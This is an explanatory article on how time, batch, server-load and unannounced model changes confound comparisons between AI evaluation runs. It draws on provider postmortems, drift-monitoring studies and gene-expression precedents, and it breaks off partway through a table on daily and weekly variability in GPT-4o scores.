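# Controlling for time and batch effects in comparisons of AI evaluation runs

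## What a comparison between evaluation runs assumes

In an AI evaluation, software gives an AI model a set of tasks, collects the answers and scores them. Developers run evaluations to see whether a new model improves on an old one. Safety institutes and outside testers run them to judge what a model can do, or what it will agree to do. Most of these uses involve comparing two or more arms, such as two models, two wordings of a prompt, or one system with and without a safeguard. Often the results for different arms come from different days, servers or versions of the testing software, and the evaluator subtracts one score from the other as if only the arm had changed.

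### From request to score

One simple safety measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government bodies that test AI, defines refusals as cases in which a language model declines a task because of its safeguards. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 harmful requests and wants to know which of two models, A and B, refuses more of them.

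The requests are the test items. A program called the harness sends each item to the model's endpoint, the address where the provider serves the model through its programming interface (API). A server then uses the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, to generate a reply. The provider may also pass the request or the reply through a separate filter. A grader decides whether the reply counts as a refusal. The grader can be a program that looks for set phrases, a second language model, or a person. The harness records the verdicts, and the share of refusals is the arm's score. A run is one execution of the items on one arm, with a start time, an end time and a configuration.

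An evaluation score depends on every stage of the evaluation as well as on the model. If the harness files an empty reply under "refused", for example, a day of server errors will make a model look more cautious. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, treats the harness, the generator of test inputs and the grader as one measuring instrument, and the score as a reading from that instrument. Replacing any of these parts can change the score even if the model stays the same. A part can also have several components of its own. For a grader that is itself a language model, *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) lists six, and a change to any of them makes a new grader: the saved model, the template around its input, the marking instructions, the rule for choosing output words, the program that extracts the verdict, and the serving software.

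The serving side is harder to inspect. NAAIMES warns that a provider or an evaluator may serve a model in a degraded state, for example because of a server software error or a coarser numerical format for the weights, and that total scores may not reveal this. It suggests running a small exploratory set of two to five items and checking that the results roughly match published ones. A set that size is enough to catch a broken deployment but far too small to detect a three-point shift in the score.

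"Batch" has two meanings here. A run batch is a group of evaluation samples that the evaluator collects under shared conditions, such as all the samples from Tuesday's session. A server batch is a group of requests, possibly from different customers, that an inference server processes together. The evaluator chooses the run batches and can log them, but ordinarily doesn't see the server batches, which the provider's software forms. NAAIMES names provider-side batching as one reason outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model always pick its most likely next word. A "batch effect", in the statistical sense, is a systematic difference between run batches, whatever its cause.

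### Confounds and sampling noise

Even with every stage held fixed, two runs of the same model would rarely give the same score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats an evaluation as an experiment on questions drawn from a much larger imagined pool. The score on each question is its expected value plus a random error that averages to zero. For yes-or-no scores with mean s over n independent questions, the standard error, the typical size of the noise in the mean, is √(s(1 − s)/n). This noise does not systematically raise or lower the mean, and it shrinks as n grows.

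A confound is a condition that differs between the arms and also affects the score, so that the evaluator mistakes its effect for a difference between the arms. Running A on Monday and B on Tuesday does not bias the comparison if nothing that affects the score changed between the runs. A strict grader does not bias it either if it is equally strict with both arms, but it does if it grades only B.

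*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) lists background processes, overheating processors, competition for GPUs, time of day and trial order among the factors that can affect a comparison in computing experiments. It warns against running all the baseline trials in the morning and all the new method's trials in the afternoon. An evaluator who calls a commercial endpoint has the same problem but is less able to inspect the machine.

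### The additive model and its bias

A simple model keeps these influences apart:

```
score = arm effect + item effect + period effect + error
```

The evaluator wants to measure the arm effect. The item effect accounts for some requests drawing refusals from almost any model. The period effect covers all conditions at the time of the run that shift every score equally.

Now let arm A run in period 1 and arm B in period 2, on the same items. Write a and b for the two arm effects, m for the average item effect, and p₁ and p₂ for the two period effects. The errors average to zero, so:

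```
expected score of A = a + m + p₁
expected score of B = b + m + p₂
expected B − A      = (b − a) + (p₂ − p₁)
```

The item effect cancels, but the period effects do not, so the estimated difference is biased by p₂ − p₁. Adding items does not reduce this bias. Pairing, which means comparing the arms item by item, does not remove it either, as Chen points out for drift common to a period.

Suppose model A refuses 70% of the harmful requests and model B refuses 69% under the same conditions. The evaluator tests A first, and then something changes that raises every refusal rate by 3 points. B therefore scores 72% and appears to be 2 points better than A, although it is actually 1 point worse.

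With 1,000 independent samples per arm, the standard error of the difference is √(0.70 × 0.30/1,000 + 0.72 × 0.28/1,000), or about 2 points. A 2-point lead is then well within the noise, and a careful evaluator would report no clear difference. With 10,000 samples per arm, the standard error falls to 0.64 points, which puts the lead more than three standard errors from zero. The evaluator would then report, with some confidence, that B refuses more.

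| Samples per arm | Standard error of B − A | 95% interval around +2 | Chance that the interval contains the true −1 | Chance that B looks significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.0 points | −2.0 to +6.0 | 68% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 0.64 points | +0.7 to +3.3 | 0.3% | 88% |

The last two columns show what would happen if the evaluator repeated the whole flawed comparison many times. Spending more on samples narrows the interval, but the interval is still centered on the wrong number.

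Messing (2026) found the same pattern in a simulation reported in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 42% of the time with few items and 7% with many. These intervals left out variation from the choice of prompt, grader and temperature. Sampling several prompts and graders, and modelling the variation among them, raised coverage to about 85%. The simulation did not include dates as an influence, so even the improved intervals don't account for a change between two runs.

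A 3-point period effect is plausible. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) followed eighteen models that did not change, using votes in which people compared two answers and could reject both as bad. The share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly for seventeen of the eighteen, and the average rise was 1.40 points a month. At that rate, two runs two months apart would differ by 2.8 points with no change in any model. Anyone tracking each model separately would have wrongly concluded that seventeen of them were getting worse.

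### The precedent in gene-expression research

If every sample of A comes from period 1 and every sample of B from period 2, the data determine only the sum of the arm difference and the period difference. No later analysis of those data alone can separate the two, a problem that has also occurred in published genetics research.

In 2007 Richard Spielman and colleagues used microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, to compare cell lines from people of European and of Asian ancestry. They reported that about a quarter of some 4,200 genes differed in activity between the two groups. In *On the design and analysis of gene expression studies in human populations*, Akey, Biswas and colleagues (2007) checked the dates in the raw files' headers and found that the laboratory had processed most of the European samples in 2003 and 2004, and all of the Asian samples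 in 2005 and 2006.

In their reanalysis, Akey and colleagues used a less conservative method than the original one and found that at least 78% of genes differed between the two populations, which they thought implausible. When they grouped the samples by processing year instead, 94% of genes differed. Among the European samples alone, where ancestry could not be the explanation, 79% differed between years. After they adjusted for year, the difference between the populations disappeared.

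Ancestry and year were so nearly the same variable that removing the effect of one also removed the effect of the other, so that last result does not prove that the populations do not differ. Akey and colleagues claimed only that nobody could attribute the differences to biology on this evidence. Spielman and a co-author, Cheung, conceded in reply that the dates were right and that the randomisation their paper described had not taken place. They stood by their findings and cited another group's study in support.

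The same thing happened with newer equipment. The Mouse ENCODE Consortium, a large project on the mouse genome, reported that gene activity grouped more by species than by tissue, so that a mouse's liver resembled its other organs more than it resembled a human liver. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man (2015), in *A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data*, reconstructed the sequencing schedule from identifiers in the data files. Only one of the five batches contained samples from both species. After they corrected for batch, the data grouped by tissue.

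When the groups are unevenly spread over the batches, statistical corrections of this sort "may lead to exaggerated confidence in downstream analyses", in the words of the full title of *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*. If every batch contains the groups in equal shares, according to the paper, batch effects add scatter and reduce statistical power. They produce false differences when the shares are unequal.

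AI evaluations now use the same design, and researchers sometimes acknowledge this openly. Chen tested how translating an AI agent's working documents into Chinese affects how often its conversations stall. Three arms, each with one translated document, ran together. The all-English baseline and the arm with all three documents translated came from sessions at least a day earlier, and the provider offered no fixed model version, so the model could have changed in between. One comparison across that gap showed a difference of 1.11 points. Even without the time gap, the study had only a 17% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Chen reports the ranking of the documents as an observation, to be settled by running all the arms again in one period.

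### When a period affects one arm more than the other

The additive model assumes that a change in conditions shifts every arm's scores by the same amount. Often there is no reason to expect this. A new filter in front of one provider's models doesn't affect another provider's, and a grader that starts penalizing long answers will lower the wordier model's scores more.

In the earlier example, the refusal rates in period 1 were 70% for A and 69% for B. If period 2 raises A's rate by 1 point and B's by 3, the rates become 71% and 72%, so B trails by 1 point in period 1 and leads by 1 point in period 2. An evaluator who runs A in period 1 and B in period 2 would find a 2-point lead for B, which is wrong for either period. When the period affects the two arms differently, statisticians call it an interaction between period and arm. The difference between A and B is then defined only for a given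 period. Alternating requests between the two arms would give the correct difference for the period of the test, but not necessarily for next month.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) reports changes in model behavior that it classes as unannounced. Every two weeks, the study's system, AI Watchman, asked several models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social and political topics and counted the refusals. In August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals of Israel-related text rose substantially, and in early September GPT-5 began to refuse text about medication abortion. Each change concerned one model's treatment of one subject, so a comparison of the two models on that subject could come out differently before and after the change, even if both models were tested within the same minute each time.

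It is less clear how common such interactions are. In the voting data from *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, the models shared most of the drift. Once the analysis subtracted month effects estimated from other models' votes, the average trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Four of the eighteen models still had a significant trend, three upward and one downward, compared with about one expected by chance. The additive model therefore fits those votes fairly well, but nobody was changing the models being voted on. There is less reason to expect a good fit for a live commercial service, because its provider can update one model and leave the rest alone.

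### Two questions an evaluator may be asking

Whether a period effect is a nuisance depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A researcher testing whether a new training method makes a model refuse more harmful requests wants to know how a given set of weights behaves under fixed conditions, so a filter that the provider switched on between the runs would confound the comparison. A regulator may want to know how the service behaves across the times when the public uses it, so the filter is part of what they need to measure, as are the effects of busy hours and the provider's updates.

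Under NAAIMES's comparability principle, evaluators should use a protocol that supports meaningful comparison between models, versions or dates. Under its external validity principle, they should test in conditions close to real use. These principles can conflict, because the more tightly an evaluator fixes the conditions, the less the result may resemble the model's performance on the public endpoint on any given day.

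Evaluators already face a similar choice about test items. NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute, notes that an accuracy figure may describe a model's performance on the particular questions in a benchmark or on the wider population of questions like them. Uncertainty is calculated differently for each, and NIST wants evaluators to state which they mean. Time deserves the same treatment. Someone asking about the service wants to know how it performs across hours and days, and a run on one afternoon samples only one period, however many items it contains. If period effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, a score from a single period carries at least that much uncertainty as an estimate of the service's average. Averaging over nine independent periods would reduce this part of the uncertainty to 1 point, while adding ten thousand items on the same afternoon would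 not reduce it at all.

A comparison of two services also needs the same spread of dates for both. If one service's average covers July and the other's covers September, the gap between the averages combines the difference between the services with the difference between the months.

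## Changes to the served model between runs

An evaluator who sends the same request to the same endpoint on two dates may reach two different systems, because the provider decides what runs behind the model name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) lists changes a provider can make without changing that name. The provider can train the model further, for instance to block a new jailbreak, a phrasing that gets past the safeguards. It can remove some of the weights or store them at lower numerical precision. It can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's text. It can install new inference software, move the model to other GPUs, or send part of the traffic to a lighter model at busy hours. Default settings can change too, such as how long the model reasons when the request doesn't specify this.

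System prompts are quick to change and hard for outsiders to see. On three occasions in 2025, the Grok model on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third. Replies alone don't show whether the shifts in refusals that AI Watchman recorded in August and September 2025 came from a new prompt, new weights or a new filter.

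### What a snapshot promises

Providers usually address this problem with snapshots, which are dated model versions that they say they keep fixed. Many also offer an undated name, which they can switch to a newer version at any time. A snapshot suggests that the weights stay the same, but the provider may still change the inference software, the hardware, the filters around the model or the defaults for unset options. Chauvin and colleagues point out that users have no practical way to check even that the model is the same.

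*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known measurement of the gap between two snapshots, gave eight tasks to the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task consisted of 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly, and the researchers labelled every reply by hand. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in its March version and 5% in its June version, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%. GPT-3.5 was therefore more cautious by 19 points in March, while GPT-4 was more cautious by 3 points in June, a difference within the noise for 100 questions. Someone who compared the March GPT-4 with the June GPT-3.5 would have found a 13-point gap, which matches neither month.

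The effect of a prompt also changed. Chen and colleagues asked the models whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The instruction raised GPT-4's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March, but only from 51.0% to 51.1% in June. An evaluator who tested the plain prompt in March and the step-by-step prompt in June would have concluded that the instruction lowered accuracy by 8.5 points. Testing them in the opposite order would have suggested that it raised accuracy by 33 points.

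The study's data support critics who said that a change in behavior is not a loss of capability, though many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% because the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, and the testing site could not run code with those marks. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the share of correct programs rose from 52% to 70%. On the prime number test, the June version had stopped writing out its steps and called almost every number composite. It scored about 51% because half the numbers were prime. Based on the published error shares, its accuracy was about 2% on the primes and nearly 100% on the composites.

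The critics were right about capability, but a comparison across the two dates is still unreliable. A harness that expects bare code will still return 52% and 10%, and an evaluator who sees only the totals will draw the wrong conclusion. The study is weaker evidence of drift because, as Chauvin and colleagues note, OpenAI had labelled the March and June versions as different. The results therefore don't show whether a provider changes a model that it says it keeps fixed.

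### Detecting a change from one token

To find unannounced changes, someone has to keep testing the same endpoint, which is expensive with benchmarks. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin and colleagues developed a much cheaper method, log-probability tracking.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each one, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some endpoints return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, usually for the top 5 to 20 tokens. A log probability of −0.69 corresponds to 50%, and −3.0 to about 5%. These values give more information than the chosen token alone because they can change well before the model chooses a different token.

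The test compares two sets of replies, for example from two dates:

1. The auditor sends a prompt made of the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output with its log probabilities. The auditor repeats this N times for each date.
2. A token may appear among the top tokens in one reply and be missing from another. The auditor then fills the gap with the lowest log probability in the reply that lacks it, since the true value can't be higher than that.
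3. For each token, the auditor averages the log probability over the N replies from each date.
4. The auditor takes the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and then the mean of these differences over all tokens. This is the test statistic, S.
5. To judge whether S is large, the auditor pools all 2N replies, deals them at random into two groups of N and calculates S again, many times over. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which S is at least as large as the real one.

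```
S = (1/n) × Σ | mean log prob of token i on date 1 − mean log prob of token i on date 2 |
```

In an invented example with three tokens, the average log probabilities are −0.4, −1.6 and −2.9 on the first date and −0.5, −1.3 and −3.1 on the second. The absolute differences are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, so S is 0.2. The shuffling in step 5 is called a permutation test. If nothing has changed between the dates, the date labels are arbitrary, and the real split should look like any random one.

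The averaging is necessary because log probabilities fluctuate even between identical requests. Other requests in the same server batch affect the arithmetic, and successive requests may run on different GPUs. A check for equality would therefore constantly raise false alarms.

Chauvin and colleagues first tested log-probability tracking on 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models, which they made by further training, deleting weights or adding noise. They scored each detection method by the chance that it would rate an altered model as more different from the original than the original was from itself. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, where 0.5 is guessing. A set of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and a method that compares longer replies scored 0.670. The uncertainty ranges of the first two overlap, so the clearer advantage of log-probability tracking is its price.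 At GPT-4.1's rates, an hourly check for a year would cost $0.14 with log probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions.

The new method could detect a single step of ordinary further training. It was much worse at detecting LoRA, a common form of training that makes far smaller changes to the model. The largest of the five models tested had 8 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards.

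### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months, a total of 42.8 endpoint-years. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, at seven of the ten providers. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37, although users might expect these models to be the most stable because their weights are public and fixed. The other three included one change to xAI's Grok 4 and one to GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They found none on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints.

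The researchers compared each run of 24 hourly replies with the next 24, and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means that the probability of a typical token changed by a factor of about 2.7. This test did not count smaller shifts, and it would have missed a gradual change that never produced a jump between two adjacent days.

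Nobody has confirmed the 37 suspected changes. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four of the providers about them, xAI and Fireworks did not answer. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Two of the 37 cases were on free endpoints and also appeared on the paid versions, so the count may include some events twice.

It is also unclear how many of these changes would have affected an evaluation score. At the provider Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial edit to the tokenizer. At another provider, Crusoe, a different token became the most likely. We can't infer a change in benchmark score from either observation. The method uses only the first token of the reply to a one-letter prompt, so it can also miss changes that affect only long answers or certain subjects.

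### From a rate to a risk

Dividing 37 changes by 42.8 endpoint-years gives an average of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If changes arrive independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one during a test period is:

```
chance = 1 − e^(−0.86 × number of endpoints × length of period in years)
```

This comes to about 3% for one endpoint over two weeks, 28% for a comparison of ten endpoints over the same two weeks, and 35% for one endpoint over six months. These are calculations from the average rate, not findings of the field study, and the providers in the average differ widely. The table applies the same formula to the six providers with the most observation time.

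| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes | Changes per year | Chance of a change in two weeks | Chance in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 | 2.2 | 8% | 67% |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 | 1.9 | 7% | 61% |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 | 0.9 | 3% | 35% |
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 | 0.8 | 3% | 34% |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 1% | 16% |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 | 0.0 | up to 2% | up to 20% |
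| All ten | 189 | 42.8 | 37 | 0.86 | 3% | 35% |

The OpenAI row gives upper limits because seeing no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years doesn't prove that the rate is zero. On the same assumptions, a true rate of 0.43 a year would still produce no changes about 5% of the time. At the overall average rate, OpenAI's endpoints would have shown about six changes, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

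A provider that upgrades its software may change many endpoints on the same day. Such shared upgrades make 28% too high an estimate of the chance that any of ten endpoints changes, but they can also shift several arms at once. The strict threshold lowers the estimate because it leaves out smaller changes. An evaluator can use these figures to decide whether a two-week gap between arms deserves attention, but not to correct a score.

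### Two accounts from Anthropic

Anthropic was not among the ten providers, but it has published two detailed accounts of its own problems. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of hardware, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025), and the bugs did not affect all three equally.

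The first bug began on August 5 and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's cloud and below 0.0004% on Google's. Two evaluators testing Sonnet 4 on the same day could therefore have had very different shares of their requests misrouted, depending on where they bought access.

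The second bug, a faulty setting on Google-made chips, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2. The third bug came from a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip. It sometimes made the system discard the most probable next token, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed that this bug affected Haiku 3.5 and thought it had likely affected some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 traffic too.

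Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect these problems for weeks. One reason McAllister gives is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer still passes. Another is probably that misrouted requests were usually a small share of the total. Suppose the model normally scores 70% on a benchmark and every misrouted request had failed. With 0.8% of requests affected, the score would have dropped by about 0.6 points, less than half the standard error of a 1,000-item test. With 16% affected, it would have dropped by 11 points, but only for a run during the worst hour. One-token tracking would hardly have done better in the first weeks, because a day's 24 requests would have had less than a one-in-five chance of including a misrouted one.

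The routing was also "sticky", meaning that later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server. One task in an AI agent test can take dozens of exchanges, so a single bad assignment could spoil the whole task. Evaluators had no way to find out in time. Anthropic opened a public incident only in early September, and its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), first gave dates for the routing bug on September 9, five weeks after it began.

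The second account concerns the product around the model. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, the company traced a month of complaints to three changes in its own tools:

- On March 4 it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, and on April 7 it reversed this.
- On March 26 it released a feature that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so that the model seemed forgetful. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
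- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. It removed the line on April 20, after a broader set of tests included one on which both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower.

According to Anthropic, none of these changes affected the API, so an evaluator who called Opus 4.6 directly would not have encountered them. An evaluator who tested it inside Claude Code would have encountered six configuration changes in 47 days. Anthropic had tested the prompt line internally for weeks without finding any loss, and its evaluations did not initially reproduce the users' complaints.

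The repair introduced a new confound because Claude Code now defaults to extra-high effort for Opus 4.7 and high effort for the other models. Anyone who compares Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6 in that tool at default settings is also comparing two effort levels, even if both runs start at the same time. Explicitly setting the same effort for both models removes this difference.

### Rerouted requests

Some changes apply only to certain requests, often the kind that safety evaluators send. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen each exchange. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities into another model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

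One restriction was hidden from users. Fable 5 would give weaker answers to requests about building frontier AI systems, a detail that Fortune (2026) traced to a paragraph in the 319-page document accompanying the release. After protests, Anthropic promised to make the restriction visible, as Silicon Canals reported. Chat users would see a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8, and API users would get a refusal with the reason. The hidden version is worse for an evaluator because a weakened answer looks like any other wrong answer in the log.

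Open refusals can still distort a score. ProgramBench asks models to reconstruct source code from finished programs, a skill that is also useful to hackers. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *交白卷也排第一？* (2026) that Fable 5 refused all 200 tasks. A zero caused by refusals doesn't show whether the model could have done the work.

Three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended access. The model returned on July 1 under the same name but with a new classifier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. A June run and a July run of "Fable 5" therefore went through different filters.

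Saxton (2026), in *Judge the whole stack, not the model card*, describes a debugging benchmark whose score fell from 86.2 to 25.9, after which some users decided that the model had become worse. Saxton's explanation is that only three of the twelve tasks in the later run reached Fable 5, and the benchmark gave the others zero. The figures come from a single commentator and don't quite fit together, since nine zeros among twelve equally weighted tasks would cap the score at 25. But the explanation agrees with what Anthropic had announced about debugging requests.

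The effect on a refusal rate depends on how the evaluator counts rerouted requests. Suppose a model refuses 70% of a set of harmful requests and its fallback refuses 90%. The provider then adds a classifier that diverts a random half of the requests to the fallback. If the harness scores whatever text comes back, the refusal rate rises from 70% to 80%. If it counts every diverted request as a refusal, the rate rises to 85%, and if it drops the diverted requests, the rate stays at 70%. Only the last figure describes the model itself, while the other two describe the service. In practice, a classifier picks out the requests that look most dangerous, so dropping them would leave an easier set of items.

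Which of these figures an evaluator gets can depend on how they access the model. In the chat application, a flagged request to Fable 5 goes to Opus 4.8, but the API by default returns a refusal that the evaluator's own code has to handle, as Heloir Yan points out in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic has also been revising the safeguards since the first launch, according to its help page on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1.

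OpenAI has used similar rerouting. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), automated monitors could send suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. The reply included the name of the model that answered. One user discovered the rerouting this way in February 2026, after a session suddenly slowed down. The log in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) shows that a December 2025 snapshot of GPT-5.2 answered. Evaluators can count the substitutions if their harness saves the returned model name for every sample. If it saves only the requested name, they will attribute GPT-5.2's outputs to GPT-5.3-Codex. In *Trusted access for cyber*, OpenAI accepts that its monitors may affect people doing legitimate security work, which would include many evaluators.

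OpenAI's safeguards can also depend on what an account has sent before. According to an OpenAI help page, a request about cybersecurity or biology may trigger extra checks, depending on the request and the account's recent activity. OpenAI may then offer the user a retry with a faster model that may be less capable. OpenAI also says in its developer documentation that it may temporarily withdraw access to some models if suspicious traffic passes a set threshold, after which requests return an error. If an evaluator sends a thousand harmful requests to arm A and then the same thousand to arm B from one account, the first run may therefore cause B to face stricter checks than A.

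## Time of day and server load

An AI provider's servers are busier at some hours than at others, and some users suspect that models answer worse at busy times. Even if the answers don't get worse, load can change an evaluation score, because slow replies can push a task past its time limit and server errors can fail some samples or remove them from the data. A change in the answers themselves is much harder to establish than these problems, which leave traces in the harness's log.

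### Slow replies and time limits

Delays can lower the scores of AI agents, which work through a task in many exchanges and usually have a time limit. They have no effect on a test that waits as long as necessary for a one-line answer. Suppose agent A calls its model 40 times, each reply takes 20 seconds, and running its commands takes another 5 minutes. The agent finishes in 18 minutes and 20 seconds, just inside a 20-minute limit. If replies take 13% longer, it runs out of time. Agent B solves the same task with 25 calls and would still finish if replies took 75% longer. A slowdown that affects both agents equally can therefore lower A's score and leave B's unchanged, even if the evaluator runs them side by side.

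Slowdowns can last for much of a working day. Anthropic's *Increased latency on Sonnet 4.5* (2026) records one on January 8, 2026 that lasted about four and a half hours and affected both the API and the company's own applications. Runs that morning and that evening would have had different amounts of usable time under the same nominal time limit.

*Agents of Discovery* (2025) tested an agent built on GPT-4.1 over five days, including a weekend. Replies came faster at the weekend, presumably because load was lower. Average scores stayed fairly stable, but they cover only the runs that succeeded. Five runs failed on the Monday and four on the Wednesday. The paper describes these failures as normal fluctuation, which may be right, but the averages would not show whether load caused them.

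### Errors, retries and missing samples

Overloaded servers also return errors. On January 12 and 13, 2026, users of Claude Opus 4.5 had about two hours of higher error rates in two incidents. According to Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026), mismatched server settings caused the load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, to overload some of them.

The effect of an error on the score depends on how the harness handles it. Suppose two identical arms, A and B, attempt 500 short tasks and 500 long ones. Without errors, each arm solves 80% of the short tasks and 40% of the long ones, so the true score is 60% for both. A runs at a quiet hour and loses no tasks. B runs at a busy hour and loses 2% of the short tasks and 18% of the long ones to server errors, because the server has more chances to fail during a long task. B therefore completes 900 tasks and solves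 556 of them.

| Treatment of B's 100 lost tasks | A's score | B's score | Apparent difference, B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 60.0% | 55.6% | −4.4 points |
| Drop them from B | 60.0% | 61.8% | +1.8 points |
| Drop the same tasks from both arms | 61.8% | 61.8% | 0 |
| Repeat them until they finish | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0 |

Counting the lost tasks as failures makes B look worse, and dropping them makes it look better because most of them were hard. With 1,000 independent samples per arm, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so the 4.4-point gap between identical arms is about two standard errors.

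In a refusal test, errors can raise or lower the score. If a model refuses 70% of harmful requests and 5% of requests end in an error, the measured refusal rate is 71.5% when the harness counts errors as refusals and 66.5% when it counts them as answers. Excluding the errors gives the correct 70%, provided they occurred at random.

Repeating lost samples is usually the best remedy, but it works fully only if the loss is unrelated to the answer. Suppose a model reasons at length in half of its attempts at a task and succeeds in 80% of those, while its short attempts succeed 40% of the time. If half of the long attempts time out at a busy hour and the harness retries until one finishes, only a third of the finished attempts are long, and the success rate drops from 60% to 53%. If the harness keeps only the final attempt, there will be no missing data in the results. Retries also run later than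 the original attempts, which matters if conditions are changing.

When the lost samples can't be recovered, an evaluator can still calculate the range in which the full score must lie. In the example, B's score on all 1,000 tasks must be between 55.6%, if every lost task would have failed, and 65.6%, if every one would have succeeded. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, because of infrastructure problems that may not have involved load. A score of 70% on 477 problems would correspond to anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, a range wide enough to matter in a comparison with a model that attempted the full set.

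### One physics question, every three hours

The remaining possibility is that the model answers differently when the servers are busy. A provider could save computing power at peak times by shortening prompts or by sending requests to a version of the model with lower-precision weights. The most direct search for such an effect is Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*. They did the study partly because Tschisgale and others had earlier observed that GPT-4o's scores on some physics problems differed significantly between runs six weeks apart.

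Tschisgale and Wulff sent one multiple-choice question to the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 through OpenAI's API ten times every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025, with the same prompt and temperature setting throughout. The question came from the German Physics Olympiad and asked how long two batteries can power two light bulbs in different circuits. Only one of its four statements is correct. The model earned 0.25 points for each statement it classified correctly, so scores ran from 0 to 1. The study collected 6,930 answers. An interruption on October 1 and 2 left nine time points without data, which Tschisgale and Wulff filled with the overall average.

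Scores averaged 0.632 and showed no linear trend over time (a fitted change of less than 0.0002 points a day, p = 0.303). They seemed somewhat lower at night in Germany and on Sundays and Mondays. Scores were highest on Wednesdays at 9:00 and lowest on Tuesdays at 3:00.

Tschisgale and Wulff looked for regular cycles using Fourier analysis, which describes a series of measurements as a sum of waves of different lengths. They compared the power, or strength, of the waves in each narrow band of frequencies, called a bin, with the power in 1,000 randomly shuffled copies of the series. Six bins were significant, meaning that their power exceeded that in 95% of the copies. The last column of the table shows each bin's power divided by the variance of the ten-answer averages, the same scaling the paper uses for the total.

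| Length of cycle | Power | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3 days | 0.000251 | 3.7% |
| 5.5 days | 0.000210 | 3.1% |
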